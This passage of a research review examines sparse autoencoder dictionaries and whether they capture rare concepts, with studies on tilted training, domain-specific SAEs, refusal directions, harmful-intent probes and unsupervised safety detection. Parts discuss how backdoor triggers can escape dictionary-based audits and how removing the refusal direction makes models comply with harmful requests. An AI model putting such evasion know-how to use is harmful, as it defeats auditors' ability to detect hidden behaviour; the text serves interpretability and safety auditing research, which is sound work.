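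The decoder directions also became more varied, with 40 principal components needed to describe most of their variation after tilting, compared with 21 without it. Some latents became more specialised in rare concepts, while others came to cover a broader mixture. On this small model, then, high error and rarity were correlated strongly enough for tilting to help with rare words. But a dictionary of 64 latents also leaves out many common features, so the result is weak evidence about which features a large dictionary would gain.

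For a more realistic test, they took an existing dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B and trained it for another 1,000 updates on text retrieved for its similarity to a sample of physics papers. They did this with ordinary training and with tilts of 500 and $10^9$. They counted an output token as covered by a dictionary if it was among the ten tokens that at least one latent's decoder direction promoted most. Rare tokens made up a larger share of the covered tokens after tilted training, and the larger tilt produced the larger share. The pattern was similar for toxic text, except that the two tilts gave the same result.

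This measure has two weaknesses. Muhamed and colleagues rescaled each curve to end at 100%, so it shows the mix of covered tokens but not how many there are. A dictionary that lost common tokens without gaining rare ones would still appear to improve. The measure also depends on what a latent would make the model write, whereas an auditor needs to know whether the latent fires when a rare concept appears in the input.

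Tilting also made the latents easier to explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent from the ten texts that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict which of ten other texts would activate it. Its predictions were better for the tilted dictionaries than for the ordinary ones. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that this is because tilted latents are broader. The few descriptions they print for a tilt of 500 fit this explanation, since those latents responded to zeros in citations, equations, punctuation and commas, all of which are common in physics papers.

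They describe the result as a tradeoff between coverage and control. Ordinary training gives narrow latents, which are better for changing one concept without affecting others, but it can miss rare concepts. Tilting gives broader latents that are more likely to respond when something rare appears. They propose labeling the latents associated with rare concepts in advance, then investigating any input that strongly activates one. For their experiment on editing a classifier, they used dictionaries trained without tilting.

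This kind of alarm works only if someone knows which latents to label. If the backdoor is unknown, a broad latent that responds to both the trigger and many harmless inputs would look much like the latents that hedging produces, and its label would probably describe the harmless inputs.

An appendix to the paper gives a theoretical argument that tilting leads to more interpretable latents, using data with one large and one small cluster. But the argument assumes without proof that tilting makes the codes for the small cluster much sparser, which is most of what it needs to show.

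The method reconstructed physics text about as well as ordinary training when 85 to 100 latents were active per token, but did worse outside that range. Muhamed and colleagues also warn that large tilts can make training slow and numerically unstable.

### High error does not always mean rare

The weights in the tilted loss depend only on how badly the dictionary reconstructs an input. A rare feature therefore benefits only if missing it causes an unusually large error. Suppose that nine inputs in a batch each have a loss of 1, and that the tenth would too, except that it also contains a rare feature without a latent. The missing feature adds the square of its strength to the loss. These are the tenth input's weights for a strong feature, a weak one, and a strong one in a batch where noise raises the loss on another input to 5:

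| Tenth input | Ordinary training | Tilt 1 | Tilt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare feature of strength 1.5 | 10% | 51% | over 99.9% |
| Rare feature of strength 0.3 | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Strength 1.5, with one noisy input in the batch | 10% | 13% | under 0.02% |

A weak feature gains almost nothing. The last row is more worrying, because at a high tilt the noisy input gets nearly all the weight, and the strong rare feature gets far less than in ordinary training. At a tilt of 500, two inputs whose losses differ by only 0.02 get weights that differ by a factor of about 22,000. So at the tilts Muhamed and colleagues used, probably only the few inputs with the highest losses in a batch have much influence. A moderate tilt might be safer, but its effect depends on the scale of the losses, so a value that suits one model may not suit another.

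Noise in this sense could be any error that a new latent can't easily fix. Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries mostly have high errors on the same passages as smaller ones. Tilting would keep giving those passages more weight even if no missing feature caused the errors. It would also tend to give more weight to inputs with unusually large activations, because squared error grows with activation size.

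Even when a rare feature causes the large error, it isn't necessarily dangerous. Unusual formatting, a rare language and a backdoor trigger could all produce large errors, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. A trigger could also be hard to find this way if its feature has a small activation but a large effect on later layers.

### Other ways of reweighting the loss

Some later losses use firing frequency or reweighting for other purposes. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) describes an SAE for removing language-specific information from multilingual text embeddings. Its training penalises any latent whose firing frequency falls below a chosen target. If $\hat p_i$ is the estimated frequency of latent $i$ and $\tau$ is the target, the penalty is the average over all latents of

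$$\max(0,\; \tau - \hat p_i)^2$$

The penalty discourages dead latents, but it also penalizes latents for very rare concepts. If the target firing rate is one token in 10,000 and a latent correctly fires on one in ten million, its penalty can fall only if it also fires on inputs that don't contain the concept.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a reweighted loss for a different reason, to narrow the gap between good reconstruction and recovery of the true features. In the paper's analysis, this gap disappears when all features are extremely sparse, so the remedy is aimed at features that are active together too often and does not address features that rarely appear in the training data.

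None of these methods can help with a trigger that is absent from the dictionary's training text, because tilting has no triggered input to give more weight to and BeFOND's correction has no gradient to enlarge.

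## Dictionaries trained on a chosen subject area

Changing the training text is a more direct approach than reweighting the loss. Muhamed and colleagues did this to train "specialized" SAEs, with tilted risk minimisation as an optional part of the method. They started with a general SAE and a small sample of text on the subject of interest, called the seed. They then searched the language model's pretraining data for documents similar to the seed and fine-tuned the SAE on them.

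### Finding text from a small seed

Their main experiment was on physics, with the same 16,384-latent dictionary for Gemma 2B that they used to test tilting. The seed was 9,200 tokens from physics papers, which they expanded to 13.9 million tokens of web pages from a collection called OpenWebText. Fine-tuning used about 4 million of these tokens. They compared three ways of choosing the pages:

- Keyword retrieval ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, with more weight on unusual words.
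- Embedding retrieval turns the seed and each document into vectors and picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the seed's. It can find relevant documents that use different words.
- Influence ranking first narrows the collection to 1% with one of the other two methods. It then estimates how much training on each remaining document would help the SAE reconstruct the seed.

The influence score for a document $z$ and seed $z'$ is the dot product of the gradients of the SAE's loss on each:

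$$\nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z')$$

If the score is positive, a small training step on the document should also lower the loss on the seed. For the decoder weights, and taking one token from each text, the gradients given earlier for a latent's weights make this product

$$4\,(f \cdot f')\,(e \cdot e')$$

where $f$ and $f'$ list the latents' activations on the two tokens and $e$ and $e'$ are the reconstruction errors. A document therefore scores highly if it activates the same latents as the seed and the dictionary makes similar errors on it. This seems a sensible way to look for missing features, since a feature without a latent causes similar errors wherever it appears.

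To compare the methods, Muhamed and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted physics papers. All three methods did better than a control dictionary fine-tuned on unselected web pages. Embedding retrieval beat keyword retrieval, and influence ranking improved slightly on embedding retrieval alone. Keyword retrieval did much worse on a second test set of physics instructions. Training repeatedly on the seed itself also helped on papers and hurt on instructions, probably because the dictionary learned the format of the papers. The methods ranked similarly on toxic text.

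Preparing the web pages for embedding retrieval cost about $5, compared with roughly $200 to train an SAE for Gemma 2B from scratch. The method still needs a general SAE to start from, so it saves money only if the alternative is training another dictionary or a larger one.

### Rare tokens as a proxy for rare concepts

Average prediction quality on physics text reveals little about rare concepts, so Muhamed and colleagues also measured how many rare tokens the dictionary covered, as in their tilting experiments. A token counts as covered if it is among the ten tokens that some latent's decoder direction promotes most. They grouped tokens by their frequency in physics papers and computed the share covered in each group.

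The dictionary fine-tuned with embedding retrieval covered many more of the rare tokens than the control, and those it covered were often physics terms. These figures were not rescaled, unlike the curves for tilted training, so they show a real increase in the number of covered tokens.

Tokens are a poor proxy for concepts. "Dark matter" and "spin glass" are made of everyday words, so a dictionary could cover every word in them and still have no latent for either concept. This measure would likewise miss a backdoor trigger made of common words. A latent that promotes a rare surname might also represent scientists' names in general. The measure also defines rarity by frequency in physics papers, where a word like "grandmother" is rare even though it is common in the general SAE's training text.

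### The biography classifier

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialised dictionaries are better for editing a model. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced test set, its accuracy was 24.4% for the worst of the four groups (male and female professors and nurses).

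They then applied SHIFT, an existing method that finds the latents a classifier relies on and switches off those that are irrelevant to its task. The general dictionaries had 32,768 latents each and covered several points in every layer. To specialise them, Muhamed and colleagues used just five biographies as the seed, retrieved 8 million tokens and fine-tuned every dictionary on them. They also ran a reduced condition, keeping only the first 4,096 latents of each general dictionary, to imitate dictionaries that lack many of the relevant features. These are the accuracies for the worst group:

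| Dictionaries | After switching off latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, full size | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, full size | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, reduced | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, reduced | 78.8% | 88.5% |

At full size, specialising the dictionaries raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points, but retraining the classifier reduced that advantage to half a point. The general dictionaries had probably already isolated gender well enough, and the classifier only needed to adjust to the edited activations.

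In the reduced condition, the retrained classifier's answers still matched the person's gender 68.8% of the time with the general dictionaries, compared with 52.1% with the specialised dictionaries and 50% by chance. The remaining general latents evidently could not remove gender cleanly, and a small amount of targeted text fixed most of the problem.

The biography comparison is still weak evidence about rare concepts, because gender, nursing and university teaching are all common topics. Keeping an arbitrary eighth of the latents removes many latents for common concepts, and fine-tuning on any text might have restored some of them. The biography comparison had no control for this, unlike the physics experiment. It also used gender labels to choose which latents to switch off, so an auditor without labels might do worse with any of these dictionaries.

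### Dictionaries for medical text

A more thorough option is to train the whole dictionary on one subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 195,000 medical question-and-answer examples, totaling 50 million tokens. These medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same sizes. A linear map from the activation also predicted less of the medical dictionaries' reconstruction error, which suggests that these dictionaries left fewer features unlearned.

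The listed examples of interpretable latents are encouraging. The medical dictionaries had latents for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the inner ear, while the listed Gemma Scope latents respond to things like the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". But these examples were selected, so we can't tell from them how many medical concepts each dictionary covers.

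Some of the improvement may come from the source and format of the text rather than its medical content. About 94% of the examples come from a single set of entrance-exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the examples into a uniform format, partly so that the dictionary would need few latents for the structure of the text. A dictionary trained on history exam questions might also beat a general one on text in that format.

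The conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for a domain is stronger than the evidence given for it. A medical dictionary could explain almost all the variance in its training text and still lack latents for the rarest diseases mentioned there.

### When fine-tuning finds nothing new

Fine-tuning a general dictionary on a subject does not always give it latents for that subject. Jacob Drori (2024), in *Domain specific SAEs*, compared three ways of using a small dataset, with 1 to 10 million tokens of textbooks for each subject and activations from Gemma 2B:

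- Fine-tune the general SAE on the textbooks.
- Train a new, small SAE on the textbooks alone.
- Train a small SAE to predict the general SAE's reconstruction error on the textbooks, and add its output to the general SAE's.

The first two preserved slightly more of the language model's performance on the textbooks. But fine-tuning hardly changed the encoder weights, so the latents fired on almost the same text as before and had the same interpretations. Drori suggests that all the latents became very slightly more specialised in physics, but that none came to represent something new.

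This makes the token-based results from Muhamed and colleagues less convincing. Their measure uses only the decoder directions, which changed more than the encoder weights in Drori's experiment. After fine-tuning, a latent might promote a rare physics term but still fire on the same text. The two studies used similar amounts of training, though the learning rates and types of SAE may have differed.

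The third method's latents typically fired much less often on ordinary web text than those from the other two methods, and were less similar to the general SAE's latents. In a blind test on maths and biology, two raters found them more specific to the subject than latents from the small SAE trained directly on textbooks. The raters marked 22 of 200 as particularly good, against 7 for the direct SAE. One of the maths latents responded to associativity and didn't fire at all on the sample of web text. These results are fairly direct evidence that targeted text can produce latents for concepts that typical data almost never contains, although they come from one language model and a handful of subjects.

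### A second dictionary for the errors

The toy example shows why reconstruction error is a useful training target. When the secret phrase was stored opposite to cooking, the dictionary left an error of (0.2, 0.2, −1.4), most of which points along the missing feature. A second dictionary trained on this error, using text that contains the phrase, would lower its loss most by learning that direction, and it would not need to represent "city" or "France" again.

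Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tested this idea with far more data. They freeze the general SAE and train a second SAE with 1,024 latents, which reads the original activation $x$ but tries to predict the error $x - \hat{x}$. If its prediction is $\hat{e}$, the combined reconstruction is

$$x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

The second SAE has no constant offset in its decoder, so it adds nothing when none of its latents fire. This should stop it from interfering with text on other subjects. They trained one for each subject on a billion tokens, using activations from Qwen 2.5 7B, and compared the results with fine-tuning the whole general SAE. The figures are shares of variance explained:

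| Subject | General SAE | With second SAE | Fine-tuned SAE | Fine-tuned SAE on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.837 | 0.448 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.829 | 0.517 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.850 | 0.515 |

On general text, the original SAE explained 0.719 of the variance. Fine-tuning reduced this by more than a quarter, while adding a second SAE changed it by less than 1%. An auditor who fine-tunes a dictionary on one subject may lose latents for dangers in other subjects. Keeping the original and adding a small dictionary for each subject avoids most of this loss. Even with all three added SAEs active at once, the combination explained 0.711 of the variance on chemistry and about 0.71 on general text.

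Training on the error may not be essential. When Koriagin and colleagues instead added 1,024 ordinary latents to the general SAE and trained only those, the results on each subject were about as good or slightly better, but the new latents fired more often and slightly reduced performance on general text. The benefit seems to come mainly from adding latents for the subject without changing the old ones.

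An undertrained second SAE can also do harm. With fewer than 100 million training tokens, it could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. Many subjects that worry auditors have much less text than that, though synthetic text might help.

These gains in average reconstruction probably come mostly from patterns that are common within each subject. For Japanese, 1,024 extra latents raised the explained variance from 0.348 to 0.695, which would be very hard to achieve with rare concepts alone. Some chemistry latents do look new. One responded to oxygen in chemical contexts, while the most similar latents in the general SAE responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk.

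### More examples or a narrower domain

Targeted text could help because it contains more examples of a rare concept and may contain fewer kinds of features overall, so fewer compete for latents.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a dictionary of limited size recovers the features most prevalent in its training data. A rare concept then gets a latent if it ranks high enough in prevalence, whether because it became more common or because other concepts became less common. The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different text will share the features prevalent in both. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of dictionaries trained on five kinds of text, compared with at most 15% for principal components, a simpler method. This suggests that a specialised dictionary partly draws on the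 same set of features as a general one.

They assume that, for every pair of features, each appears without the other in some inputs. Narrow data may not meet this assumption. If two features always appear together in the chosen text, the dictionary cannot separate them.

More examples alone could have a large effect. Suppose that a concept has a frequency of $10^{-8}$ in typical text and $10^{-5}$ in text on its subject. With the illustrative cutoff of $0.1/N$ used earlier, these are the dictionary sizes needed to give it a latent:

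| Share of training text on the subject | Concept's frequency | Latents needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{-8}$ | 10 million |
| 10% | about $10^{-6}$ | about 100,000 |
| All | $10^{-5}$ | 10,000 |

This calculation uses the same decline in frequency with rank for every mixture, so it leaves out the possibility that a narrower domain has fewer features. If a subject had fewer features, the last figure would be even lower.

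Anthropic reported a result in September 2024 that seems to support the first explanation. The 34M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons, so the team added synthetic text on the topic to the usual training mixture, and more specific latents appeared. Features from the broad text still competed for latents, but the added share of text may have been large. In related work, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained one dictionary on a "90% bio mix", which is close to a narrow domain. In that work, adding biology text improved latent-based classifiers on every synthetic test set but not on the human-written one, so some of the new latents may have been specific to the style of the synthetic text.

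The idea that narrow subjects need fewer latents has less support. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Llama 3.1 8B on different kinds of text, with the same number of active latents and training tokens. Tested on the kind of text they were trained on, the dictionaries explained 0.680 of the variance for general web text, 0.667 for mathematical text and 0.716 for Python code. If narrowness made a subject much easier to represent, the mathematics dictionary should have explained more variance than the web text one. The comparison is rough, because a large collection of mathematical web pages is still varied and an exam dataset may be much narrower.

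The fine-tuning results from 2025 are better evidence that latents move from general text to the subject. The fine-tuned SAE had the same number of latents as before, but it improved on chemistry and got much worse on everything else. Both explanations are probably right, but none of these studies measured how much each contributes to rare concepts. A clean test would add the same number of examples of a concept to broad text and to narrow text, train a dictionary on each, and check which dictionary has a latent for the concept.

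### How much subject text is enough

Repeating a small dataset cannot make up for concepts that are missing from it. In 2026 experiments by Koriagin and colleagues, the average reconstruction of a dictionary with 32,000 latents levelled off at about 40 million distinct tokens of web text. Repeating those tokens then worked almost as well as using new ones. But if tokens were independent, a sample of that size would have a 67% chance of containing no instance of a feature with frequency $10^{-8}$. Koriagin and colleagues recommend using the smallest sample that reaches the plateau, which saves storage but is a bad way to find rare features in typical data.

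Targeted text greatly reduces this problem. At the subject frequency of $10^{-5}$ in the example above, 13.9 million tokens would contain about 140 instances of the concept, more than three times as many as 4 billion tokens of typical text. But larger dictionaries still need more text. With the largest training budget, the distinct text needed to reach the plateau roughly doubled each time the dictionary size doubled, from 20–40 million tokens for 16,000 latents to 160–320 million for 128,000. If that trend continued, a dictionary with a million latents would need over a billion tokens. O'Neill and colleagues trained medical dictionaries of that size on only 49 million, so many of the latents may have been poorly trained.

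### Choosing the subject in advance

Researchers seem to be training separate dictionaries for separate datasets more often. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) found that training on chat data helped with refusal features, and concluded that a single general SAE for every task looked less likely to work. *AnyBottle* (2026), a method for selecting the concepts that matter for a task, fine-tunes an SAE for each dataset from a shared starting point. Image models have a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* reports that a general SAE becomes unreliable on fine-tuned versions of CLIP as the target images become less like the everyday photos in ImageNet.

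All of these methods require someone to choose the data, but they don't require labelled examples of each concept, as a supervised probe does. With a seed of physics papers, a dictionary can find physics concepts that nobody listed beforehand. Specialised dictionaries are therefore most useful when an auditor suspects that a subject area matters but doesn't know which concepts within it to look for.

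The results also depend on how well the seed represents the subject. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a physics seed containing only common words such as "energy" and "force" would probably retrieve text that lacks the rarer concepts. Even with a good seed, ordinary training favours whatever is common in the retrieved text, so they added the tilted loss.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a series of SAEs, each on the reconstruction error left by the one before, without choosing a subject area. On typical text, though, each new SAE would still minimise average error, so it would tend to learn the most common features that the previous ones missed and leave the rarest until last.

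A backdoor is a particularly hard case because its trigger may be unrelated to the subject of the behaviour it causes. An auditor who suspects that a model writes insecure code could collect millions of tokens of code without including the phrase that triggers the behaviour. Retrieval from the pretraining data won't find the phrase either if the attacker introduced it only during later fine-tuning.

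## Tests on harmful requests and hazardous topics

Harmful requests are easier to study than unknown triggers because researchers have thousands of labelled examples. They can use these to train a supervised probe, which tests whether the model's activations contain the concept. If the probe detects the concept but no single latent does, the dictionary has either lost the information or spread it over many latents. Several studies since 2024 have made this comparison, and dictionaries trained on typical data have mostly done badly. However, the main studies didn't measure how often the concept occurred in the dictionary's training text, so it is unclear how much of the poor performance is due to rarity.

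### The refusal direction

Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in activation space that largely controls this. To compute it, researchers average the activations at the end of harmful requests and subtract the same average for harmless ones. If they remove this direction from all the model's activations, the model complies with many requests it would otherwise refuse. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues used this known direction to test dictionaries, since a good dictionary should be able to reconstruct it from a few latents.

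One study compared two ReLU dictionaries trained on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One dictionary learned from the Pile, a broad text collection, and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The Pile documents were also wrapped in the model's chat format. On chat text, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance and the Pile dictionary 75%, a fairly small difference.

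The difference was much larger for refusal. Let $\bar f_i$ be a latent's average activation over a set of requests. The refusal direction according to the dictionary is then

$$\hat r = \sum_i \left(\bar f_i^{\text{ harmful}} - \bar f_i^{\text{ harmless}}\right) d_i$$

Kissane and colleagues computed this from 64 pairs of requests, kept only the latents with the largest coefficients, and refitted those coefficients to match the true direction as closely as possible. The Pile dictionary needed more than 32 latents to match the direction better than the chat dictionary did with one.

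The chat dictionary's top latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile dictionary's top latent fired on formatting tokens, often at the end of the model's answers. Its second latent fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent most closely aligned with the refusal direction seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the words "bomb" and "terrorists". An auditor would probably label it "harm" and not realise that the dictionary had no good latent for refusal.

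The chat latent also had more influence on behaviour. On 100 harmful instructions, removing its direction prevented more refusals than removing the Pile latent's direction, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

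These results come from one small model, with one dictionary per dataset, and random variation between dictionaries can be large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B that differed only in random seed shared just 30% of their latents, although ReLU dictionaries like those in the refusal study were more stable. Refusal itself may also be less simple than it looks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several distinct directions related to refusal. Steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, but different effects on how it refused. Some of the 32 latents may therefore represent real parts of refusal, in which case needing many latents is not entirely a failure.

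### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a harder test in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They tried to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful, including prompts that contain a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply despite its safety training.

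The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some harmful prompts had jailbreaks added. Others had their task changed to an innocuous one, such as only counting the words in the text. A second test set of 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included jailbreaks and innocuous tasks that were not in the training data.

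The metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A supervised probe on the raw activations reached 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new kinds. The best single latent could not fit even the training prompts. Probes on 5 to 20 latents came close to the supervised probe on familiar prompts but were clearly worse on new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

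The original dictionaries, from Gemma Scope, were trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts. Fine-tuning them on chat conversations closed about half the gap to the supervised probe, and training new dictionaries on chat data alone did about as well. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning text made no significant difference. These prompts should have helped if the only problem had been that harmful requests were too rare in the training text, but the measurements were noisy and could have hidden a modest improvement.

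To find out whether the dictionaries had lost the information or only scattered it, Smith and colleagues trained probes on the full reconstructions. These are the drops in performance compared with a probe on the raw activations:

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

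The reconstructions kept nearly all the information needed for familiar prompts, so single latents failed there mostly because that information was spread across latents. On new kinds of prompt, the reconstructions lost some useful information, and fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of it. Chat data therefore seems to have helped mainly by gathering the information into fewer latents.

### Lost, scattered or never a feature

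A reconstruction can't contain information about a concept that the original activation lacks, since the dictionary computes one from the other. Peng and colleagues give this as a basic reason why SAEs do worse at detecting known concepts. For a linear probe with weights $w$, we can work out exactly where the information went:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

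The sum shows how much each latent contributes to the probe's score, and the last term is the part left in the reconstruction error.

In the tilted version of the toy example, the secret phrase has the direction (0, 0.6, −0.8). The reading of a probe along that direction rises by 1.5 when the phrase appears. The France latent's activation rises from 1.3 to 2.2, which accounts for 0.54 of this increase. The other 0.96, or 64%, is in the error. When the phrase is stored opposite to cooking instead, the whole increase is in the error.

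However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, whereas a feature is something the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, illustrate the difference with a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. Removing the 16 latents best aligned with the probe changed the model's answer on 6% of statements, compared with 12% for 16 latents that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the output, and about 1% for 16 random latents. Many of the latents best aligned with the probe therefore had little effect on the model's answers.

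A probe can also combine many features into something that the model never represents as one concept. Smith and colleagues consider this possible for harmful intent, which depends partly on what the people labelling the data counted as harmful. Their other explanations are that the latents are unclean, that the dictionary lacks some relevant directions, and that a sparse probe can use latents for accidental patterns as easily as latents for the real signal. They suspect a mixture of these. Only the missing directions would clearly be the kind of failure the allocation argument predicts.

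### Classifiers for biological-weapons prompts

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported somewhat better results in October 2024. They trained two classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, one on latents and the other on raw activations.

The results depended heavily on how information was combined across a prompt. When each latent was represented by its highest activation anywhere in the prompt, the latents did about as well as raw activations on synthetic test sets, or slightly better. On prompts written by people, raw activations at the last token did better. The latents had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where they scored 0.96 and raw activations scored 0.90. That dictionary was the one trained on 90% biology text, so the result doesn't show that a dictionary trained on typical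 data would do as well.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone. Unexpectedly, it did about as well as the classifiers on latents or raw activations. They suggest that the L1 penalty causes this by making latents fire too weakly, which leaves a small remnant of every active latent in the error. The toy dictionary leaves similar remnants. On the token "Paris", the error was (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), and a sensitive probe could detect France from the second number even though France has its own latent. So finding a concept in the error doesn't prove that the dictionary missed it, and researchers also need to check the latents and the reconstruction.

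The latents helped find mistakes in the data. One latent for academic formatting instructions, such as requests for 2,000 words and italic headers, had become evidence that a prompt was harmless. When Bricken and colleagues added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers rated almost all of them harmless. Smith and colleagues found that a latent for question marks separated their two sources well, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed this before training the final probes, so the supervised probe's excellent results are partly due to the SAE.

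### Scarce and unbalanced labels

Each group tested one main task, so the results could depend on the task. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, from recognising basketball players to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran these tasks mainly on Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents.

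The researchers expected SAE latents to help most when labels were poor. With only a few examples, a classifier that starts from meaningful concepts has less to learn. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and also tried adding wrong labels. To make the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who trains several kinds of probe and picks the one that does best on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the practitioner's results.

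On average, the SAE probes didn't help at any number of examples or any balance of labels. Ordinary probes also did better in a direct comparison with wrong labels. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues examined why SAE probes had looked better in Anthropic's results. When they pooled latents across the prompt as Anthropic had, SAE probes beat last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% without pooling. But when they gave the ordinary probes learned token weights, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Anthropic had pooled raw activations by taking the maximum of each dimension, which worked badly in their tests because single dimensions rarely mean anything. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's dataset, so the advantage on translated and encoded prompts might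 still be real.

In their own translation example, however, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after they translated the text into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so the latent was narrower than the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* likewise found that latents used to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones transferred inconsistently to new domains. An auditor who monitors a latent that detects weapons requests in English could therefore miss the same requests in another language.

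Dictionary size made little difference to the probes in these tests. If rare concepts were the main problem, a dictionary with a million latents should have done noticeably better than one with 16,000. But most tasks seem to involve fairly common concepts, which even the smallest dictionary should cover. A concept with few labelled examples is also not necessarily rare. A probe might be trained on only two happy tweets, but the dictionary's training data includes many thousands of examples of happiness.

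Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that evaluations like these mostly used well-defined tasks, good labels and test data similar to the training data, so they may underestimate how useful SAEs are in practice. The objection is only partly fair, because Kantamneni and colleagues tested wrong labels and, on eight tasks, used test data that differed from the training data. The DeepMind study focused on new kinds of prompt.

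### Finding concepts without labels

Peng and colleagues offer a better defence of dictionaries. They argue that SAEs are for discovering concepts, whereas all of these tests start with a concept that someone has already chosen and labelled. In their safety-related example, a dictionary's latents helped researchers discover that people rating chatbot answers often preferred toxic ones, without anyone having to suspect this beforehand.

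Peng and colleagues add that latents can be useful for discovery even if they are unreliable. Once a latent suggests a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and check whether the pattern is real. This catches false leads, but if the dictionary has no latent for a concept, researchers get no lead to check. The argument for using dictionaries to discover rare hazards therefore depends on whether they have latents for those hazards, which is in doubt.

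One can also look for unknown dangers without naming them at all. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, flag activations that look unlike those from safe text. Their simpler method works as follows:

1. Run the model on about 200,000 safe examples and convert the activation at the end of each response into latents.
2. Group the examples into clusters with similar latents, and record each cluster's average.
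3. Keep only the latents that fire on the most safe examples, usually 1–2% of the dictionary.
4. For a new input, find the nearest cluster and add up how far the kept latents are from its average. A large distance counts as suspicious.

On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, this method scored an average of 0.904 at separating safe inputs from harmful requests, hateful text and jailbreaks. A second method, which fits a small dictionary adjustment to each cluster and flags inputs with high reconstruction error, scored 0.909. Supervised probes scored 0.97 to 0.99. A standard statistical model of the raw activations, with no dictionary, scored 0.903, so the dictionary added almost nothing to average detection, although it might help someone understand why an input was flagged.

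Step 3 discards the rare latents, which made almost no difference on three of the five models and raised the score by about 0.1 on the other two. The method needs only an unusual pattern among the common latents, not a latent for the danger itself. It might therefore detect some concepts that the dictionary missed, if they change the activations of the common latents enough.

False alarms are the main weakness. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe inputs, the simpler method caught between 26% and 68% of unsafe ones on the larger models. At that threshold, if one request in 10,000 were harmful, there would be about 500 false alarms for each one. Unfamiliar harmless inputs also looked suspicious. When Chen and colleagues added two new sources of harmless text, the score fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models, including a smaller one. Labels for 1% of the unsafe and unfamiliar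 data brought the score back above 0.96, but an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have the unsafe labels.

### How rare the tested concepts were

The studies differ greatly in how often the dictionary would have seen the concept:

| Concept | Dictionary's training text | Frequency in that text |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The Pile or chat logs | Not measured, probably far lower in the Pile |
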